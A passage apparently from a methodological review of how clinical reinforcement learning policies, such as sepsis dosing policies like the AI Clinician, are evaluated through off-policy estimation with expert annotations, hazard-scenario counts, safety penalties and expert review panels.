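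The weights *w* add up to 1, and $\pi_{b^+}$ replaces the behaviour policy with the average share of weight that each treatment receives in that state, whether from outcomes or from predictions. If experts annotate every alternative and all the weights are equal, the formula for a course of several steps simplifies to

$$\hat v_t=\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)\left(r_t+\gamma\hat v_{t+1}\right)+\sum_{\tilde a\ne a_t}\pi_e(\tilde a\mid s_t)\,g_t^{\tilde a}$$

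For a deterministic policy, this means following the patient's real course until the clinicians first depart from the policy, then using the expert's prediction for the rest. Evaluating one such policy therefore takes at most one prediction per patient, whereas annotating every alternative for 1,000 patients with 13 steps and 25 possible doses would take 312,000. Asking only for the predictions the policy needs would reveal its recommendations to the experts, so the team should mix in questions about other doses.

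The formula also shows how much of the result may be opinion. In the earlier example of a 20-step course, clinicians followed the policy throughout for only about 1.2% of patients, so the estimate for everyone else would end in a prediction. In Tang and Wiens's simulations, the effective sample size rose from 77 to 994 out of 1,000, but that number no longer measures how much evidence comes from patients. A team should report the effective sample size together with the share of the estimate that rests on real outcomes.

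### What happens when the experts are wrong

In their experiments, Tang and Wiens generated the annotations from the true values in Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulator, without involving clinicians, and then added errors. They tested a range of policies on 50 datasets of 1,000 simulated patients, with rewards between −1 and 1.

| Evaluation | Typical error | Rank correlation with true values | Correctly judged better or worse than the clinicians |
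|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 0.113 | 0.60 | 76.5% |
| Annotations added as extra patients | 0.128 | 0.09 | 50.0% |
| Reweighted, perfect annotations | 0.013 | 0.995 | 95.7% |
| Reweighted, annotations assume usual care afterwards | 0.070 | 0.96 | 86.8% |
| The same, corrected with a model | 0.028 | 0.98 | 90.1% |

The last two rows concern a likely misunderstanding about the care that follows the alternative dose. The method needs the patient's expected result if staff give that dose now and follow the policy from then on, but clinicians are more likely to imagine usual care afterward. Tang and Wiens correct for the difference using a transition model learned from the records. Any fault in that model, such as the early discharges that Ji and colleagues found, can therefore affect the corrected annotations.

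Random scatter in the predictions did little harm, even with a standard deviation of 1 on a scale from −1 to 1. A consistent error is more serious. With equal weights and one decision per patient, the resulting error in the estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_e}\left[\left(1-\pi_b(a\mid s)\right)\varepsilon(s,a)\right]$$

where ε is the average error in the experts' predictions. If they overestimate survival by 10 percentage points for a treatment that clinicians give to 5% of such patients, the estimate is 9.5 points too high. Asking more experts does not help if they all learned the same mistaken belief. The error is also largest for rarely used treatments, with which clinicians have least experience.

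Mandyam, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *CANDOR*, reduce the effect of such errors by using annotations only to train a model of the reward, $\hat R^+$. They then correct the model with real outcomes:

$$\hat V=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\left[\hat R^+(s_i,\pi_e)+\frac{\pi_e(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_b(a_i\mid s_i)}\left(r_i-\hat R^+(s_i,a_i)\right)\right]$$

The estimator adds the reward model's prediction under the policy to the model's error on treatments that patients received, reweighted to match the policy. Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because it can tolerate errors in either the reward model or the weights.

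For example, clinicians gave treatment B to 20 of 100 similar patients, and the policy would give it to all 100. A model trained on experts' estimates predicts 90% survival on B, but only 14 of the 20 survived. The doubly robust estimator gives each of these 20 patients a weight of 5, so its correction lowers the estimate by 20 points to the observed 70%. Tang and Wiens's equal-weight estimator would give 86%, because it uses the experts' 90% for the other 80 patients. If nobody had received B, there would be no outcomes to correct the model with, and the doubly robust estimate would also be 90%. The correction therefore protects against experts' mistakes only for treatments that appear in the records, although the team asked experts largely to fill gaps in those records. It also assumes that the team knows the behaviour policy, which has to be estimated in hospital data.

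Mandyam and colleagues also tried using the annotations in the correction term, with or without using them in the reward model, but the experts' errors carried over into these estimates. Their experiments covered only single decisions. The only test on real records used MIMIC-IV data on intravenous potassium, and the reward was based on whether the potassium level was normal two hours later. OpenAI's o1 language model supplied the annotations for this test instead of a clinician. With 100 annotations, the version that used them only in the reward model had the lowest error of all the methods tested, and Tang and Wiens's estimator had the highest. Adding more annotations improved the estimate at first, then made little difference.

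In later work, *APRIL*, Mandyam (2025) had language models predict clinical measurements after an alternative treatment and converted the predictions into rewards. In most cases this improved the estimates, up to a point. *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (October 2026) covers annotations from several sources under a limited budget. The main uncertainty is still how well practising clinicians can make these predictions. A team can test part of this skill beforehand by hiding the outcomes of real patients and asking clinicians to predict them from the chart and the treatment given.

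### A cause that no record contains

All these methods can miss confounding by a variable that isn't in the data. In the opening example of severe and mild patients, leaving severity out of the data gave an estimated mortality of 9.5% under "never treat", when the true mortality was 27.5%.

Influence analysis does not reveal the error in the false estimate. No patient changes that estimate by more than 1.0%, while a single patient can change the correct one by 1.3%. Prototypes would not reveal the error either, because severe and mild patients have the same recorded readings and so resemble the same prototypes. Clinicians appear to treat half of these patients, which looks to an expert like an ideal basis for comparing treatment with no treatment.

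Annotations can correct the estimate if the experts know more than the dataset contains. Suppose they read the nursing notes of the 1,000 treated patients, recognise who was severely ill, and correctly predict that 455 would have died without treatment. Adding the 95 actual deaths among the 1,000 untreated patients gives 550 deaths among 2,000 patients, or 27.5%. Experts who see only the recorded readings and know from experience that 9.5% of untreated patients with such readings die would leave the estimate at 9.5%.

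The doubly robust version gives the wrong answer even with the well-informed experts. Its reward model would predict 27.5% mortality without treatment, but only 9.5% of untreated patients died. The correction removes this difference as if it were the experts' error, which returns the estimate to 9.5%. When the records are confounded, the same correction that protects the estimate from poor judgement also removes the effect of good judgement.

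Calculating both versions is therefore useful, because a large gap between them means either that the experts are too pessimistic or that clinicians withheld treatment for reasons missing from the data. To find out which, the team can take patients with similar readings, some treated and some not, and check their notes for the clinicians' reasons. But if clinicians withheld treatment because a patient looked well and didn't record it, the team won't be able to tell from the notes which explanation is right.

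## Testing the policy against clinical hazards

To check a policy for dangerous advice, clinicians first define hazard scenarios, which are combinations of patient condition and treatment that they consider dangerous. The developers then count how often the policy recommends that treatment to patients in that condition. This requires no importance weights or simulated patients because it doesn't estimate how patients would have fared under the policy. The count can mislead if the scenario is poorly defined or the records omit the reason for an unusual treatment.

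### From a feared harm to a count

Suppose a clinician worries that the policy will give too much fluid. The harm is fluid collecting in the lungs and other tissues, the patients at risk have already gained a lot of fluid, and the dangerous action is another large dose. The team has to set numerical thresholds for "a lot" and "large", using only variables in the records. The developers run the policy on every recorded time step where the patient is at risk and count how often it recommends a large dose. They also count how often clinicians gave one. If the policy does badly, they change it and count again with the same definitions.

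The sepsis work took this approach from AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method developed at the University of York. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the method into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage adds evidence to a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe to use in a particular setting. Developers must trace every requirement on the model to a hazard in the whole system, then check with domain experts or simulations that meeting the requirement would control the hazard. In the paper's main example, a car might miss a stop sign, so its detector must find any stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames.

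AMLAS was designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples, and sepsis records contain no label for the correct dose. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapt AMLAS to reinforcement learning. They argue that a single action in a single state is hard to classify as safe or unsafe, so developers should analyse sequences of steps. For example, one requirement lets their simulated vehicle spend up to 20 time steps in a danger zone. They also have an independent team write the plan for verifying the policy.

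### Four scenarios for the AI Clinician

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician. The research team included three of the policy's original developers. Clinicians wrote four scenarios, covering too little and too much of each drug, and refined them over several rounds. Two scenarios use central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to whether the patient needs fluid. Pressures in the table are in mmHg.

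| Scenario | Patient's condition | Unsafe action | Data points in this condition | Clinicians took the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mean blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | 29,089 (3.0%) | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| B | Mean blood pressure above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 micrograms/kg/min | 118,869 (12.1%) | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | Mean blood pressure at most 55, central venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 661 (0.07%) | 356 (53.9%) |
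| D | Mean blood pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15, more than 10 litres of fluid gained | Fluid above 240 mL per hour | 9,409 (1.0%) | 3,517 (37.4%) |

Across 984,269 data points from MIMIC-III, clinicians made 21,489 unsafe decisions by these definitions, or 2.2%. The original policy recommended 20,079. After the researchers retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision, it recommended 18,929, which is 6% fewer than the original policy and 12% fewer than the clinicians. The original policy had already achieved more than half of the reduction relative to the clinicians.

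No universal threshold defines low or high blood pressure, so the researchers compared clinicians with the original policy over a range of thresholds. The policy made fewer unsafe decisions in scenarios A, B and D at every threshold, while the difference in C was not statistically significant. However, the test treated every data point as an independent decision. Many points come from the same patient, and the AI Clinician gives the same dose to everyone in the same state, so the p-values overstate the certainty.

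The clinicians' four figures add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the stated total. Some decisions may belong to two scenarios, or one of the figures may be a misprint. The researchers also counted the unsafe decisions of all three in the training data, the same records in which the retrained policy had learned from the penalties. Counting them in patients from another hospital would be a fairer test.

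The study also set no limit on how many unsafe recommendations would be acceptable. Doing slightly better than the clinicians is a weak standard if the clinicians' figure is in doubt. A review team should agree on an acceptable rate for each scenario before it sees any counts.

### Why clinicians so often met the definition of unsafe

Clinicians left more than half of the patients in scenario A untreated, although Festor and Komorowski call the scenarios "unquestionably dangerous" in *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), a University of York blog post about the project. Scenario A also accounts for about 73% of the clinicians' unsafe decisions, so the overall comparison depends heavily on whether that scenario is soundly defined.

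Some of these decisions may be real errors, made under time pressure or because staff were busy with other patients. Others may have had reasons that the dataset doesn't record. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude patients whose active treatment had been limited or withdrawn, but they acknowledge that some dying patients remained, and staff may have deliberately left these patients' low blood pressure untreated. A wrong reading, like the brief drop in blood pressure that an intensivist dismissed when reviewing influential records, could also put a patient in the scenario.

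The definition may also be too broad. The researchers trained a separate model to predict unsafe decisions in each scenario, to find out which patients clinicians left untreated. In scenario A, these decisions were associated with less organ failure, low lactate, no sedation and little fluid given so far. The researchers suggest that clinicians tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. If so, a reading below 55 doesn't reliably identify patients in danger, and the scenario needs another condition, such as raised lactate or low pressure lasting several hours.

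The results for scenario D look more like a problem with clinical practice. Clinicians tended to give large volumes of fluid to patients who were already overloaded and producing little urine. This is a common response to failing kidneys, but the researchers say it may be harmful and may not improve the kidneys' blood supply. Scenario B also has exceptions. After some brain haemorrhages, for example, doctors deliberately use vasopressors to raise blood pressure well above normal.

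The policy's lead over the clinicians is 1,410 decisions, or 9% of the clinicians' decisions in scenario A. The lead would disappear if clinicians had good reasons for that many of those decisions and no such reasons applied to the patients for whom the policy gave unsafe advice. A team can estimate how often there were good reasons for a flagged decision by taking a random sample, perhaps 50 by clinicians and 50 by the policy, and having intensivists read the notes without knowing who chose the treatment.

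Festor and colleagues did not compare the outcomes of safe and unsafe decisions because of the problems with off-policy evaluation. Such a comparison would not settle the question. Clinicians tended to leave less severely ill patients untreated, so a simple comparison could easily make leaving low blood pressure untreated look beneficial.

### Why most of the unsafe advice remained

The researchers found the 30-point penalty by trial and error and describe it as just enough to alter the policy. If they kept the original reward of ±100, the penalty is equivalent to a 15-percentage-point increase in mortality. The algorithm will therefore still choose an unsafe dose if, in the records, it appears to lower mortality by more than that. Such an apparent benefit can arise by chance when only a few patients received the dose.

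The way the AI Clinician groups patients probably weakens the penalty further. Suppose clinicians gave no treatment at 100 time steps in one state, and the patient's pressure was below 55 at 10 of them. The average penalty for giving no treatment in that state would be only 3 points, or 1.5 percentage points of mortality. The algorithm may reasonably keep recommending no treatment because of the other 90 time steps, but it would then give the same advice when pressure is low. The original policy's variables also did not include central venous pressure. Unless the researchers added it, the policy could not distinguish the patients in scenario C from others with similar readings.

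A larger penalty would remove more of the unsafe advice but could distort the policy in other ways. Even at 30 points, seven unsafe decisions subtract 210 points before discounting, which is more than the 200-point difference between survival and death. A course in which the patient dies without any unsafe decision would then score higher than one in which the patient survives after seven. The right size also depends on how long the courses are and how often the hazard occurs, so a penalty tuned on one hospital's sepsis patients may not suit others. Xu and colleagues similarly say that hand-set rewards often fail to carry over from one disease to another.

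### What a value of 99.5 would mean

Festor and colleagues report an estimated value of 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the clinicians. With a reward of ±100 and no discounting, mortality *m* follows from

$$100-200m=99.5,\qquad m=0.0025$$

This would be one death among 400 patients, or 99.75% survival. In the AI Clinician's original data, 18.9% of patients died within 90 days, which is about 76 in 400. No intensivist would believe that better doses of fluid and vasopressor could save 75 of those 76. The clinicians' value of 0 is equally hard to believe, since it would mean half their patients died.

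Discounting makes the estimate even harder to accept. With the original discount factor of 0.99 and an average course of 14.4 steps, a policy under which every patient survived would score only about 87. A score of 99.5 would require nearly all the weight to fall on survivors whose records were one or two steps long. Both ends of the interquartile range over 2,000 resamples were 99.5, as expected if nearly all the patients given weight in the estimate had the same outcome. Alternatively, the researchers may have left out the discount or rescaled the values so that current care scores 0 and universal survival scores 100. On that scale, 99.5 would still mean preventing almost every death.

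The fall from 99.5 to 90 is also hard to interpret, because the new reward combines survival with penalties for unsafe decisions. The researchers expected some fall for this reason and conclude that retraining did not harm performance. The 9.5 points could mean about one penalised decision for every three patients if survival stayed the same, or a rise in mortality of nearly five percentage points if the penalties contributed nothing. To tell these apart, developers should score both policies with the original reward and report the number of unsafe decisions separately.

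### Penalties, prohibitions and limits

According to a University of York blog post, the safety review began with the concern that nothing in the AI Clinician's program prevented it from making obviously dangerous decisions. The researchers added penalties that make the algorithm less likely to make such decisions but still don't prevent them.

A prohibition removes the dangerous doses before the policy chooses. If *x* is the patient's actual readings, *s* the state and *H* the list of forbidden combinations, the recommendation becomes

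$$\pi(x)=\arg\max_{a:\,(x,a)\notin H}Q(s,a)$$

The program checks the patient's own readings, so a patient with a pressure of 50 is protected even if most others in the same state have normal pressure. Violations of the listed rules fall to zero without any tuning. Developers should still retrain the policy with the prohibition in place, because the original values were calculated as if the policy could use the forbidden doses later.

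However, a prohibition also enforces every mistake in the definition. Under scenario A, the system would have to recommend treatment for the dying patient, the fairly well patient whose doctors accept a low blood pressure, and the patient whose monitor gave a false reading. It would also choose the best of the remaining doses, which might be one that clinicians have rarely given to such patients. Rules may conflict as the list grows. If one rule forbids withholding fluid when blood pressure is low and another forbids fluid boluses in heart failure, a patient with both conditions could have very few permitted doses, or none.

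Prohibitions therefore suit treatments that clinicians almost never have a good reason to give. Scenario B comes closest to this, since clinicians took the action only 2.5% of the time, but the rule would have to exempt patients who need a high pressure. In scenario A, it would be better for the system to withhold its recommendation and alert the clinician to the low pressure. A penalty is more suitable when the danger depends on circumstances that the dataset only partly describes, because strong evidence can override a penalty.

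Researchers have also tried setting a limit on unsafe events. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) points out that conventional sepsis studies set no such constraints. Its method maximises the expected reward among policies whose expected total safety cost stays below a cap:

$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_{c_j}^\pi\le\bar c_j\ \text{ for each cost } j$$

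Clinicians can then state how much of each hazard they would accept instead of guessing how many points it is worth. Imrie and colleagues explain that these algorithms adjust the balance between reward and hazards during training, so the team doesn't have to find it by trial and error. But the cap applies to the average over all patients. A cap of 0.1 unsafe decisions per patient would permit a policy that makes ten such decisions for one patient in a hundred and none for the rest, so the team should also ask to see the worst individual treatment courses.

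### Safety limits based on lactate

Two studies from June 2026 define safety mainly by lactate, which rises when tissues receive too little blood. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* presents MedGym, a benchmark for treatment policies. In its sepsis task, the safety cost at each decision point is the number of clinical criteria violated, from 0 to 3, with lactate as the main criterion. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* trained policies with a limit on lactate and tested each one 100 times under each of five random seeds. These policies produced fewer unsafe courses than policies without the limit and scored better on treatment effectiveness.

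These costs measure the patient's condition, whereas Festor's scenarios test the treatment decision. A patient who arrives with high lactate therefore counts against a policy even if it recommends the right treatment, and a reckless dose adds no cost until the simulated lactate rises. Measuring the patient's condition can reveal harm from a sequence of doses that nobody thought to list. But it depends on the simulation responding to treatment as patients do, and repeating the test with new seeds doesn't check whether it does. MedGym also gives each criterion the same weight by default, a choice that clinicians should review.

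### Sudden changes in dose

Two years before the four-scenario study, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, tested for sudden large changes in vasopressor dose, a hazard that appears only when consecutive steps are compared. The blood concentration of norepinephrine, a vasopressor, halves within seconds or minutes, so clinicians usually change the dose gradually. A sudden large increase can cause dangerously high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat, and a sudden stop can make blood pressure collapse. The researchers adapted an earlier neural network policy and looked for jumps between no vasopressor and the highest dose level, a change of 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute.

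Clinicians made such a jump at least once for 57 of the 2,160 test patients (2.6%), while the learned policy recommended at least one for 756 (35%). The policy chose each dose from the patient's current state without accounting for how much the dose had changed since the previous step.

Jia and colleagues then added the change in dose to the state and a penalty for large jumps to the training objective. The number of patients with a jump fell to 170 (7.9%), still three times the clinicians' figure. The share of steps with a vasopressor also fell, from 38% to 24%, compared with 15% for clinicians, so part of the improvement may come from using the drug less often. The reported result also doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. As the formula is written, the penalty depends only on which dose has the highest value, and a small adjustment to the network usually doesn't change which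 dose that is. The penalty would then do little to guide training, and the added state variable may account for most of the improvement.

The safer policy had a lower estimated value than the original learned policy, so a team that relied on the estimate would have chosen the original, which had more jumps in dose. A hard limit on dose changes would have eliminated the jumps, but it would also have blocked a rapid increase for a patient whose circulation was suddenly failing. Clinicians may have had similar reasons for jumps in some of the 57 patients.

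### What a fixed list misses

A policy can pass all four of Festor's scenarios and still be useless. For example, a policy that gives every patient a low vasopressor dose and 50 mL of fluid per hour would have no unsafe decisions in all 984,269 data points, because it never withholds both treatments and never gives the maximum of either. It would outperform the clinicians and both versions of the AI Clinician on this test, although most of these patients need no vasopressor. The retrained AI Clinician moved slightly in this direction by recommending more low-dose vasopressors. The researchers suggest that it was correcting untreated low blood pressure, but no scenario tests for giving the drug to patients who don't need it. Developers should run a constant policy like this one as a control, and clinicians should add a hazard for every easy way of avoiding the existing ones.

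The list would also have missed the treatment that Ji and colleagues judged likely to harm the patient recovering from bypass surgery. The recommended fluid comes to 212 mL per hour, below the threshold in scenario D, and the vasopressor dose is far below the threshold in scenario B. The threshold for fluid already gained has a similar weakness. A patient who received 250 mL per hour and lost none of it would take 40 hours to gain 10 litres, and scenario D would not apply until then.

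Scenarios that judge each step separately also miss the jumps in dose that Jia and colleagues found. If a patient's mean pressure stayed at 70, a policy could alternate between no vasopressor and the highest dose without meeting any of the four definitions. Both studies also applied the policies to patients whose condition resulted from the clinicians' treatment. If the policy had chosen the earlier doses, some patients would have reached other conditions, including hazardous ones. The team can look for these by also counting violations in roll-outs, provided it has checked the simulated courses.

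Other hazards are hard to define from the available data. Festor and colleagues name several that a finished system should cover, including giving a fluid bolus to a patient with heart failure, fluid in the lungs or acute respiratory distress syndrome (a severe inflammation of the lungs). Some of these diagnoses may appear only in notes or scans. The team can find more possible hazards by collecting clinicians' objections to individual recommendations and turning each one into a new scenario. It should withhold some scenarios from the developers until the policy is final, so that the count also covers hazards the policy was not trained to avoid.

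Even a long list of hazards will be incomplete when the system enters use. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer that went through AMLAS and is now in clinical trials and clinical use. During deployment, it emerged that the system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The original hazard analysis had not included this hazard and was re-evaluated as a result.

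## Choosing cases and running an expert panel

Clinicians who read individual recommendations can object for reasons missing from a hazard list. For their objections to count as evidence, a team has to control which patients they see, what they know about each one, and whether they choose a treatment before seeing the policy's recommendation. Published panels differ widely on these points, so similar results can mean different things.

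### Random and targeted samples

A random sample of decisions lets the team estimate how often the policy gives faulty advice. Suppose clinicians review 60 random recommendations, each for a different patient, and find no faults. The highest fault rate *p* that would still produce this result one time in twenty is

$$(1-p)^{60}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/60}\approx 0.049$$

With 95% confidence, the fault rate is therefore below about 5%, which still allows nearly 50 faulty recommendations in every 1,000. This calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every fault. If they recognise only four in five, the upper limit rises to about 6%. Taking several decisions from each patient weakens the result further, because a policy that misjudges a patient once may well misjudge the same patient again a few hours later. Three decisions from each of 20 patients might carry only as much information as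 30 independent decisions, which would raise the limit to 9.5%.

A random sample is also a poor way to find faults that affect unusual patients. If a type of patient makes up 1% of the cohort, the chance that at least one appears among 60 cases is

$$1-0.99^{60}\approx 0.45$$

Even if the policy endangered every patient of this type, the sample would probably include none of them. The team would need 299 cases for a 95% chance of including at least one.

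To find such faults, the team has to search for them deliberately. It can select rare doses, surprising roll-outs, or decisions on which the policy and the treating clinicians differed most. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (Desman, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examined the tenth of insulin decisions with the largest disagreements. In the internal test data, blood glucose in these cases averaged 142 mg/dL, and clinicians gave an average of 5.9 units where the policy recommended 1.8. A panel could learn a good deal about this specific disagreement by reviewing a few dozen such cases.

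*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* used six cases chosen for their complexity. The criteria included severe organ failure, abnormal results in at least five body systems, and several plausible treatments that differed widely. The researchers also searched by hand for situations clinicians know to be difficult, such as a patient with heart failure and borderline blood pressure who has recently received a lot of fluid.

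Results from such cases are weak evidence about ordinary patients. Across the study's whole test cohort, the AI system's estimated value was 2.97 points higher than the clinicians'. For patients whose plausible treatments differed widely, it was 1.43 points lower, although that estimate was also compatible with no difference. A review limited to complex cases may therefore test the system where it performs worst. The system ranks treatments by mortality among 100 similar past patients and is not a reinforcement learning policy. The same procedure would work for such a policy, however, because the panel never saw the system's output.

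In *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal (2020) selected patients at random but required at least half to have received a vasopressor at some point, because only 35% of patients in the dataset had. They also required records of at least 48 hours, which leaves out patients who died or recovered quickly. A vasopressor quota is sensible, but a team that uses one must reweight its results to calculate a rate for the whole dataset. For example, if the policy gives faulty advice for 10% of vasopressor patients and 2% of the others, the rate is 6% in a sample split equally between the two groups but 4.8% in the whole dataset.

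### Writing the vignettes

A vignette is a short written description of a patient at the moment of a decision. For the six sepsis cases, the researchers took vital signs, laboratory results and recent treatment from MIMIC-IV and added findings from the discharge notes, such as physical examinations and scans. One vignette describes a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection, just admitted to intensive care with a blood pressure of 71/53. Her lactate and creatinine results are pending, so the rater has to decide without them, as her doctors did. Another describes a man with metastatic pancreatic cancer who does not want resuscitation or intubation but otherwise wants aggressive treatment so he can go home to his family. The vignette includes his wishes because raters need them to judge how aggressively to treat him.

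Discharge notes are a risky source for vignettes because doctors write them after the outcome is known. A doctor who knows that the infection was in the gallbladder may describe the first morning as if that had been clear at the time. Someone who doesn't know the outcome should check that staff could have known each fact in the vignette when they made the decision.

The added findings also give the raters information the policy did not have. If they then reject the dose it recommended because of crackles in the lungs, the objection is valid, since the policy would have recommended the same dose at the bedside. But the team cannot tell whether the policy learned something wrong from its data or lacked the finding. Giving half the raters only the variables the policy uses can separate these explanations.

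Even a careful vignette leaves things out. In the experiment that later used these six, 22 physicians wrote that details such as fluid status and bedside assessments would help them decide. The response form should therefore let raters say that they would examine the patient first, and ask what they would look for. If most raters give this answer for a case, their forced choice of a dose is weak evidence for or against the policy. The sepsis form partly solved this by offering conditional treatments, such as giving less than a litre of fluid and starting a vasopressor if the patient does not respond, but the AI system could not recommend them. When a panel rates a conditional plan above every treatment available to the policy, the problem is the list of actions the policy can choose from.

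Raters may also react to a problem that none of the available treatments addresses. One of the six patients has a blood sodium of 109, when a normal level is about 140. This is an emergency in itself, and some fluids can correct it dangerously fast. A low rating for fluid in this case could reflect worry about her sodium, her lungs or her heart. The panel needed to discuss this case more than most, and having raters write down the main reason for each low rating would have shown why.

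### Recruiting the raters

Raters' independence from the project matters more than their number. *Automatic therapy planning based on concept drift* (Ramírez-Cruz, Sucar and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy that chooses exercise games for arm rehabilitation after a stroke. The only rater was a physiotherapist who had also helped set the priorities in the policy's reward, so the physiotherapist's agreement with the policy partly shows that the algorithm learned what the physiotherapist had asked for. The researchers acknowledge this overlap.

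Other panels may not have been independent either. In Desman and colleagues' study, the raters' initials match those of co-authors. Li and colleagues, who work at Imperial College London, recruited three consultants from its linked hospital trust. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, recruited three endocrinologists from one of the hospitals whose records had trained their insulin policy. Clinicians at the same hospital often treat patients in similar ways, and a policy trained on that hospital's records has learned to do the same. A panel should include people from hospitals that contributed no data.

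| Panel | Cases | Raters | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* | 6, selected for complexity | 5 intensivists | Rate every listed treatment from 1 to 7 |
| Li and colleagues, sepsis | 10 patients, random with quotas | 3 intensive-care consultants | Give a dose and a measure of uncertainty |
| Ramírez-Cruz and colleagues, stroke rehabilitation | 72 sessions, half of them generated | 1 physiotherapist | Choose one of four actions, then see the policy's choice |
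| Wang and colleagues, diabetes | 40 random patients, then 40 random cases from another hospital | 3 endocrinologists | Give doses, rate plans, choose between two plans |
| Desman and colleagues, insulin after heart surgery | 20 random patients | 2 intensivists | Rate nine day-long regimens per patient |

With a single rater, the team cannot tell a fault in the policy from a personal preference. The five sepsis experts each had 15 to 22 years of intensive-care experience, which suggests they are knowledgeable but makes them unlike the junior doctors who may use the advice at night. Nurses and pharmacists are also worth including because they may know that a dose is impractical to give or dangerous alongside another drug.

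### Recording the rater's own decision first

Raters who have seen a recommendation tend to look for reasons why it might be right. Each rater should therefore write down a treatment before seeing the policy's, and the team should lock the answer. The physiotherapist did this for all 72 sessions. For half of them, the physiotherapist watched a video of the session and knew the game and its difficulty. The other half came from a statistical model of the real sessions, so the physiotherapist had only a list of performance values to judge. The researchers then revealed the policy's choice among four options (keep the game, switch to a similar one, make it harder or make it easier) and asked whether the physiotherapist agreed.

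The reported agreement was 63 of 72 cases, or 87.5%. It is unclear whether this counts sessions in which the physiotherapist and the policy made the same choice (concordance) or sessions in which the physiotherapist accepted the policy's choice after seeing it (acceptance). A team should report the two separately because they can differ considerably, since a clinician may find an option reasonable even if it wasn't their own choice. The real sessions also came from three healthy adults, so none of the cases shows how the policy would treat someone recovering from a stroke.

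For doses, an exact match is too strict a test. Li and colleagues proposed what they call shadow mode, in which clinicians and policies decide on the same patient histories without seeing one another's answers. Each clinician enters a preferred dose and a measure of how uncertain it is, which the method treats as a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and spread $\sigma_i$. The P-score averages the height of these curves at the dose under review, so it is highest for doses near what clinicians would choose. The C-score is the proportion of the *N* clinicians who could accept the dose:

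$$C(a)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i(a),\qquad c_i(a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p(a\mid\mu_i,\sigma_i)\ge 0.01\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The researchers also counted the decisions for which the C-score was zero, meaning that the dose was outside every clinician's limits.

| Average over 10 patients | Recorded dose | AI Clinician | Li and colleagues' policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid, C-score | 0.578 | 0.622 | 0.644 |
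| Fluid, outside all limits | 13.3% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| Vasopressor, C-score | 0.700 | 0.467 | 0.644 |
| Vasopressor, outside all limits | 3.3% | 23.3% | 3.3% |

The percentages fit 30 decisions, three per patient. If so, all three consultants ruled out the AI Clinician's vasopressor dose in seven decisions and the recorded dose in one. The pilot was small, but its result is consistent with Ji and colleagues' finding that the AI Clinician often recommends vasopressors where clinicians usually give none.

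For fluids, the consultants ruled out the treating clinicians' dose in four of the 30 decisions, more often than they ruled out either policy's dose, so the recorded dose may be an unreliable standard of comparison. Li and colleagues suggest that something missing from the data may explain such cases, such as an intervention that the monitoring records did not show. If so, the clinicians had information about the patient that the consultants lacked. Including the recorded dose as a control therefore gives the team a rough check on whether its vignettes contain enough information.

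The cut-off of 0.01 needs care because the height of the curve depends on the units. A clinician who would give 500 mL, with a standard deviation of 50 mL, has a curve that peaks at 0.008 when the dose is in millilitres, so the formula would count 500 mL as unacceptable to this clinician. In litres, the same clinician would accept anything from about 320 to 680 mL. Asking clinicians for the lowest and highest doses they would accept would avoid the problem and be easier for them to answer. A rater who set very wide limits would still accept almost everything, so the team should report the width of the limits alongside the score.

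### Hiding the source and the outcome

When the panel rates treatments, it should not know which one came from the policy. Some clinicians would mark down a machine's dose, and others would assume it was based on something they had missed. Removing the label may not be enough, because the AI Clinician's recommendation of 848 mL for the patient recovering from bypass surgery would stand out among doses of 500 mL and a litre. The team should round the options to amounts that staff would order and present them all in the same format. The options should include the treating clinician's choice and at least one that is deliberately poor.

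The five sepsis experts avoided the issue by rating every listed treatment without knowing which ones the AI system preferred. The team can also reuse these ratings when the developers change the policy. But rating every treatment takes a lot of work. Six cases required 88 ratings from each expert. For the AI Clinician, which has 25 possible dose combinations, 60 cases would require 1,500 ratings from each expert.

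Raters should not know how the patient fared either. Desman and colleagues wanted the best possible reference doses, so they had two endocrinologists recommend insulin for each hour of the first day after surgery while looking at the whole day's record, including the doses given and the glucose levels that followed. But if glucose fell to 60 mg/dL two hours after a dose of four units, an endocrinologist who can see the fall will recommend less, even if four units was a sound decision at the time.

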